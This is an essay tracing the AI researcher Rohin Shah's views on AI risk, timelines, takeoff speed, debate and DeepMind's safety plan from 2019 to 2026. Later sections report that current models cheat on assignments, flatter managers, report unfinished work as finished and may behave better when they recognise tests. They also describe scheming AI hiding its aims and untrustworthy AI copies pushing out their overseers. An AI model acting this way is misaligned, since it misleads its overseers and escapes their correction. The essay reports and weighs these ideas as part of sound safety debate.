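Shah agreed with most of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, especially that MIRI's arguments were plausible but not very strong evidence. Christiano was optimistic partly because many technical problems look intractable and then are solved after ten years of effort. Shah accepted this for clean algorithmic problems, but he didn't think alignment was one, since nobody could state it without vague words like "trying", so he thought it might take longer.

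Hanson thought AGI was probably centuries away and that most safety work done now would be wasted. Shah wrote that he agreed with almost all of this, even though it was kind of an argument against his own job. The only main disagreement he named was about how much you can lose by delegating to an agent smarter than you. Hanson thought the economics literature showed that such losses are limited. That seemed crazy to Shah if the agent is perfectly rational. Oddly, Shah didn't mention timelines here, though a few paragraphs earlier he had given AGI a 50% chance within 20 years.

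Shah broadly agreed with Gleave except on emphasis and on the 30% estimate for current techniques, which Gleave put at 10 to 20%. Shah was less worried than Gleave about how to get information on what humans want, and more worried about how to make an AI that tries to do it. This is a little surprising, since Shah's own research was on learning what humans want. He had told AI Impacts that for a while he couldn't see any research he could do that felt useful for solving alignment, but that he was starting to see some.

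### Why race?

Gradual progress gives developers time to fix problems, but they might not take it if a rival is close behind. Shah was less worried about this than most of his colleagues. He argued that racing a little faster gives a developer a little more power over the future but slightly raises the chance that everyone dies, including the developer. He considered this a bad trade whatever the other developers did, so he expected all of them to be cautious.

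This depends on how bad it is to lose. Suppose a company with an even chance of coming first values winning at 100, a rival's victory at 90, and extinction at 0. If cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60%, its expected value rises from 95 to 96, and an added extinction risk of just over 1% cancels the gain. If it values the rival's victory at only 10, the same shortcut raises its expected value from 55 to 64, and is worth taking unless the added risk exceeds about 14%. Shah accepted this kind of exception. He said he would worry more if a small lead could bring decisive power over everyone else, or if some developers still didn't believe in the risk when powerful AI arrived. He expected a lead in AI to shift the balance of power only gradually, so his optimism about races also depended on gradual takeoff.

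Wei Dai suggested that AI companies might behave like energy companies, some of which have played down the risks of climate change. Shah thought the comparison failed because climate change doesn't hurt energy executives much personally, while an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. But he granted another reader's point that even a selfish executive who wants to survive has little reason to count the loss to future generations, and so will accept more risk than is good for humanity.

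Soon after issue 80 came out, he backed away in its comments from an argument he had just published. He wrote that over the past week he had become less optimistic about overcoming race dynamics, mostly because of conversations with people at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and its governance group, who specialized in a subject that wasn't his own. He didn't say what they had told him, wasn't sure how far to change his mind, and remained "broadly optimistic".

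In spring 2020, Shah still thought incentives would favor alignment. Issue 96 was about a long conversation between him and Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI. When a reader asked afterwards what else they disagreed about, Shah said he thought people would have incentives to make AI aligned, most obviously because AI researchers don't want to destroy the world. He guessed that Shlegeris was less hopeful about this.

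### Gradual or sudden

Shah said his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was that he expected a gradual takeoff. He thought a gradual takeoff could still be fast. In his interview with AI Impacts, he pictured AI reaching twice human level, then three times, then four, possibly in quick succession. He feared a system that went from below human level to 10,000 times above it within a week. If that happened, he put the chance of doom at 70%, maybe more, although he trusted this number less than his others because he couldn't picture such a world.

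His figures limit how likely he can have thought a sudden takeoff was. Let *d* be the chance of a discontinuous takeoff and *g* the chance of doom if takeoff is gradual. His total risk of 10% then means

0.7*d* + *g*(1 − *d*) = 0.1.

Since *g* can't be negative, *d* can be at most 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. That limit assumes gradual takeoff carries no risk, which Shah did not believe. When a reader described a flaw in a popular safety method that became fatal over a couple of years of continuous progress, Shah said that cases like this were why he had said 90% and not 95% or 99%. If *d* was 5%, gradual takeoff would carry a risk of about 7%. The limit also depends on his 90% estimate, and doubles to about 29% if you start from the 80% he also mentioned.

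The longest technical argument under issue 80 was about whether spending alone could cause a sudden jump. A reader imagined a lab spending $1 billion on an automated search for better network designs and stumbling on AGI, although no earlier system had come close. Shah asked why a $100 million search wouldn't have found something almost as good first. If designs score at random between 0 and 1, the best of *n* designs scores *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. That is about 0.990 for 100 designs and 0.999 for 1,000, so spending ten times as much barely improves the result.

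The reader replied that designs for AGI might be extremely rare, so that ten times as many tries would mean ten times the chance of finding one. Shah answered that designs for *almost*-AGI should be much more common, so a search would find those first. This is convincing if ability rises smoothly as designs get better. But if a small change in design can hugely change what a system can do, designs for almost-AGI may not be common. Shah's main evidence against this possibility was that machine learning hadn't worked that way so far.

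Shah did expect a jump in the number of tasks at which AI beats people. In his opinion on Hanson's interview, he suggested that humans can learn almost any task because of a few underlying abilities, such as absorbing culture. Once AI got close to human level on these, it would "suddenly" start to beat people at many tasks. He thought the number of such tasks was a poor measure of progress because it changes little until AI is nearly at human level. In the comments he instead used an economic test, under which takeoff is sudden if world output doubles within one year without first having doubled within four. By that test, the sudden arrival of AGI would not be enough for a sudden takeoff, since AGI would also have to transform the economy very quickly.

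Shah kept returning to the subject, and the headline of issue 97 was the question of whether history has any examples of large, robust discontinuities. His risk estimate also went up. In an exchange about *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, he first guessed that longtermists' work might halve the risk, from 10% to 5%. He then said he had been thinking about discontinuous takeoff and was pretty pessimistic about it, which should maybe add about five percentage points to the first figure and four to the second, making them 15% and 9%. If a sudden takeoff carried a 70% chance of doom, five extra points would correspond to about a 7% chance of such a takeoff, so he may have mostly left those worlds out of his original 10%. A reader joked that people might have to stop calling him an optimist. Shah replied that people who called him one were probably comparing him with MIRI,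 where he wouldn't be surprised if the median estimate was around 50%.

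## Mid-2020 to 2026: language models, timelines and later statements

In mid-2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Shah mentioned this ability in the title of issue 102. A few issues later, he wrote that he didn't find it very plausible that the chance of AGI within 20 years was below 5%. He granted that neural networks usually find the simplest way to do a task, which seldom involves general reasoning. But he said more complex and varied tasks seemed to bring them closer to it, with GPT-3 as the latest example. He had put the chance at 50% a year earlier, so this was not a great shift in his view.

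### What moved his timelines

Issue 121, later in 2020, led with a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, of when someone would build transformative AI. The term roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra started with the computation needed to train such a system using the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so she used six comparisons with biology, as Ahuja and Schmidt explain. One uses the computation a human brain does while growing up, another uses all the computation in evolution, and a third uses the size of the genome. The other three imagine a neural network about as powerful as a brain and estimate how much training it would need. Cotra divided her probability among the six and, according to Epoch AI, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She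 then projected hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending to estimate when somebody could afford the training.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave the results as a chance of about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Shah later said he had basically adopted these timelines, mainly because the report was consistent with his own model and included consequences he had never calculated. He ignored the genome comparison and put little trust in the comparisons with the brain's lifetime and evolution, preferring the three based on neural networks.

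It is hard to see how the report agreed with what he had said in 2019. He had given even odds of AGI within 20 years, which meant a median of 2039, so adopting Cotra's figures made his forecast about a decade later, in the year GPT-3 came out. AGI and transformative AI aren't quite the same thing, and he hadn't been very confident in the 2019 numbers, but a decade is a large gap. His earlier forecast also looks better now. In March 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credited the report with foreseeing the AI boom but found a timeline centered on the 2050s no longer plausible. It said the current discussion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

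People kept asking Shah whether the latest AI result had shortened his timelines. In a forum comment, apparently from 2022, he answered with what he labeled an unfair rant. Nobody could know which way he should change his mind, he wrote, without knowing what he had expected to see. Suppose you give AGI by some date a 30% chance, and are 90% sure that a certain impressive result will appear this year. If you would drop to 12% without it, then seeing it can only take you up to 32%, because the two cases have to average out to what you believe now:

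0.9 × 32% + 0.1 × 12% = 30%.

The rule is correct, but it applies only to results the forecaster actually expected, and other people can't check what he expected unless he wrote it down.

Shah named two exceptions, Cotra's report and OpenAI Five, the Dota-playing system. He had been extremely surprised that OpenAI Five worked with a standard training algorithm, without advances in methods that break a long task into smaller ones. He immediately started looking for a new model of AI progress and took more than a year to find one he liked. By this account, GPT-3 did not move his timelines much. When a reader suggested that learning from a few examples was a sign of faster progress, Shah replied that bees can do it too, with much smaller brains.

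Sometimes even the direction of an update is unclear. Issue 173 ended the hiatus, which Shah put down to being busy as well as tired. It covered two DeepMind language models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on four times as much data with the same computing power. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

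The Chinchilla paper estimated how large a model to train with a given amount of computation, *C*. It estimated that the best number of parameters, *N*, grows as *C*ᵃ with *a* close to 0.5, whereas earlier work had put *a* at 0.74. Training a model ten times larger would therefore take about 22 times the computation under the old rule (10 to the power 1/0.74) and 100 times under the new one (10 to the power 1/0.5).

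In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah gave two readings of what Chinchilla implies for timelines. Cotra's neural network comparisons fix the size of the model first, so under that method Chinchilla implies that transformative AI needs more computation and will come later. Extrapolating what AI can do with a given amount of computation suggests it should come sooner, because Chinchilla is better than expected. Shah wasn't sure whether people using Cotra's method should also lower their estimate of the model size required, since the reasoning behind that estimate hadn't obviously changed. A small model beating a much larger one does seem like some reason to lower it.

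### Data or objective

Shah thought the growth of language models mattered more for what safety researchers should study. In 2021, issue 156 of the Alignment Newsletter led with an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen on the scaling hypothesis, the idea that making a suitable type of network larger and training it on more varied data can produce ever more sophisticated behavior.

Branwen imagined a model that predicts text one character at a time. If there are 64 possible characters and it guesses at random, its error is 6 bits, because 2⁶ is 64. Learning which letters are common reduces the error to 4 or 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model can write sentences that sound human but may treat a dead character as alive. People score about 0.7 bits, though that figure is very uncertain. Once the easy gains run out, the model can only improve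 by learning things that rarely help, such as how to add fourteen eggs to six. Branwen argued that most of what we call intelligence comes from removing the last fractions of a bit of error.

Shah called this easily the most important hypothesis for forecasting AI, and found it a bit shocking how few people took it seriously. Its main effect among safety researchers seemed to be to make short timelines even more fashionable. He knew of only three or four who had changed what they worked on.

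Shah himself concluded that the data a model trains on matters much more than its training objective. In the comments he estimated that choosing an objective takes tens of bits of information, while a dataset contains millions. He thought a language model probably wouldn't persuade people to become more predictable when it got the chance, as it might if it were "trying" to predict the next word, which is how people often picture it. He expected that developers would have ended up with much the same model if they had trained it to fill in missing words instead.

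A commenter objected that some objectives might make an aligned model far more likely than others. Shah agreed that his argument didn't rule this out, but he still believed that any reasonable objective would do. If he was right, you can't infer an AI's goals from the reward or loss function its developers used, which undermines one line of reasoning behind the classic argument for AI risk. But his claim was about the initial training on text, so it applies less to models that developers later train with rewards.

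### Arguments too long to check

Debate and iterated amplification both rely on people being able to judge a long argument by looking at small parts of it. In early 2021, issue 132 of the Alignment Newsletter, *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, covered a problem that Beth Barnes and colleagues had found with this. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a wrong answer, with a few bad steps in it. In the cases *Debate update* describes, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the bad steps are, so the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

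For example, if 2 steps out of 500 are bad, a judge who checks 10 at random will catch one only about 4% of the time. The judge can't reject every argument like this, because a correct answer may also need 500 steps, and a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about it. Researchers had already found ways, such as cross-examination, to stop debaters from being evasive or switching definitions, but these don't help much when the debater being questioned doesn't know where the mistake is. The problem had been a theoretical worry, but Barnes and her colleagues saw it in debates about physics problems.

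Shah pointed out that it affects iterated amplification too, since a person splitting up a question might end up with an argument of this kind. He wasn't sure it would matter in practice and thought that methods for making AI robust might deal with it. But he said he was very confused about this and wanted to see more work on it.

In forum comments from around early 2025, Shah still saw promise in debate and suggested using it to train a general-purpose reasoner, which could then watch other AIs for dangerous actions. He also said he tended to be more excited than the person he was talking to about techniques with a broad argument behind them, even if nobody had yet found a very compelling use for them, because he expected people to find better uses later.

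### The exchange with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of optimism. In late 2021 he and Ngo debated how hard alignment is, and Shah sent both of them a draft summary for the newsletter. The log Shah and Yudkowsky published contains the draft, Yudkowsky's objections and a longer conversation.

Yudkowsky argued in the debate that companies will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either someone careless destroys the world, or somebody first uses AGI for a "pivotal act" that prevents this. Both require plans that change the world, and the simplest way to get such plans is what he calls consequentialist reasoning, in which a system forecasts what will happen, looks for obstacles and searches for ways around them. Developers select for AI that does impressive things, so they will eventually get this reasoning, but this selection doesn't determine what the plans aim at. Most aims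 lead to convergent instrumental subgoals, so he expects a catastrophe by default.

In the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), Shah wrote that he strongly agreed that consequentialist reasoning is scary, that high-impact plans require it, and that people will build AI that produces such plans. But he was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

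One reason was that a safety measure can be useful without solving the problem. Ngo had suggested building an AI that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out. Shah thought such a plan could cause extinction only if it was so complicated that the people following it didn't see where it led. So the measure might work until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that a plan powerful enough to save the world is also dangerous when people carry it out, and that an AI whose plans are too weak for this is no more useful than a rock. His example was a superintelligence that designs nanomachines, with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check. His objection is good if saving the world takes something like nanomachines, but weaker if AI can help in steps that people understand.

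Shah therefore wished the debate had focused more on whether AI that isn't yet scary could do better alignment research than people. In his draft, he wrote that Yudkowsky considered this plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it was not plausible at all, because such a system is dangerous simply by being able to do work that powerful, and compared the idea to asking for "nonwet water". Shah had chosen the word "plausible" because Yudkowsky had earlier listed the idea among the more plausible miracles one could hope for. In the published version, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky thought any AI able to make a real difference to alignment research was almost certainly already dangerous.

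This stemmed from a disagreement about how AI improves. Shah expected AI's rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amounted to consequentialist planning, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, AI should be useful for research for some time before it can defeat its overseers, though that period might not be long enough.

Shah also thought that AI might end up with a good enough goal without much work on alignment, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects. He didn't argue for either point in the issue, but a separate forum comment helps explain his view of coordination. He thought that people without detailed expertise predict better by assuming that stable, large-scale features of the world will continue than by modeling the underlying causes. He thought such modeling was common on LessWrong and blamed it for disagreements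 about how good humanity is at coordinating.

In issue 171, he cautiously called it "non-trivially probable" that partial measures would be enough, and used the same phrase for AI ending up with a good enough goal. These claims conflict with the view that doom is nearly certain, but they are too weak to imply the 90% he gave in 2019.

Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that optimists never describe a concrete plan. He said that they imagine their AI designing nanotechnology when asked how powerful it will be, and giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He argued that no single system could be both that powerful and that safe. Asking for a description of a single system is a useful test for any proposal. However, being concrete doesn't make a story likely, so a detailed one about nanomachines may also be wrong.

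### At DeepMind

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a long paper, coauthored by Shah, on its approach to AGI safety. The paper assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort grow. It also predicts that if AI speeds up AI research, it can speed up safety research too. It proposes two lines of defense against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, partly through amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge an AI's work, as in debate. They then add monitoring and limits on access, which can reduce harm even if the model is misaligned.

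In forum comments written after Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Shah denied that his employer's real plan was to have AI do its alignment research for it, a claim critics often make about every AI company. He thought using AI for alignment research was much like hiring, where an employer wants people more competent than itself and accepts some risk that a new employee will be disruptive or will do bad work that it can't recognize as bad. He thought these risks were more severe with AI, but argued that nobody would describe his safety plan as "to hire people".

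Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, extended the comparison. He imagined a nonprofit that hires ten thousand copies of one worker who thinks 50 times faster than everyone else, and puts some of them in charge of hiring. If the copies are untrustworthy, they can hire more like themselves and eventually push out the founders. He added that current models cheat on assignments, flatter their managers and sometimes report unfinished work as finished.

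Shah answered that human employees do these things too and are better at not getting caught. If these were the only problems with AI-driven research, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. Kokotajlo replied that things don't go fine with humans either, because nonprofits often drift from their missions. Shah accepted this but didn't see it as a massive risk that somebody had to address. He also said that current models' good behavior was not much evidence about scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims until it can act on them, because the models weren't capable enough yet. The comparison to human employees works best while people can still recognize bad work, and obfuscated arguments are one way they could lose that ability.

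Another critic wanted to see Shah's plan for superintelligence. Shah said that if he had one, it was to keep forecasting AI's abilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. The critic expected a large project to have a detailed roadmap. Shah thought this was true of projects of up to about ten person-years, but not of large, novel ones such as startups. He agreed that a method that worked on AI unable to take over must at some point also work on AI that can, but he thought this step would be much smaller than the one from Gemini 3 to superintelligence. Yudkowsky's complaint about concreteness applies here too, and Shah's answer again depends on gradual progress.

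His comments from around early 2025 are similar in tone. He objected to the "doom mentality" of a safety plan that treated a long list of measures as essential. He thought that monitoring the written reasoning of the first AI to significantly speed up alignment research would very likely be enough, provided that people could read the reasoning and that it reflected how the AI really reached its answers. He considered what would happen after that uncertain. He seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs would be mesa-optimizers in the strong sense, with an explicit goal that you could find and replace. He also thought it plausible that dangerous misalignment wouldn't arise by default. He gave no new overall estimate of the risk in these exchanges.

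### Two of the 2019 predictions

In issue 80, Shah said he was optimistic mainly because he expected people to see problems in advance and solve them. His exchange with Kokotajlo contains some evidence that roughly fits this expectation. Developers had noticed that models flattered people and cheated on assignments, and Kokotajlo, the more pessimistic of the two, granted that both behaviors seemed to have become less common after work to reduce them.

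But Kokotajlo also warned that newer models recognize tests, so they might behave better in tests than in real use. Success with visible habits is only weak evidence that people would catch an AI hiding its aims.

Shah had also predicted that AI would get easier to understand as it got more powerful. Kokotajlo agreed that people have somewhat better access to a model's real thoughts than to another person's, and that research on looking inside models had progressed.

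However, better tools could explain that progress even if the models were no easier to read. To test Shah's prediction, researchers would have to apply the same measure to weaker and stronger models and see whether the stronger ones were easier to read.
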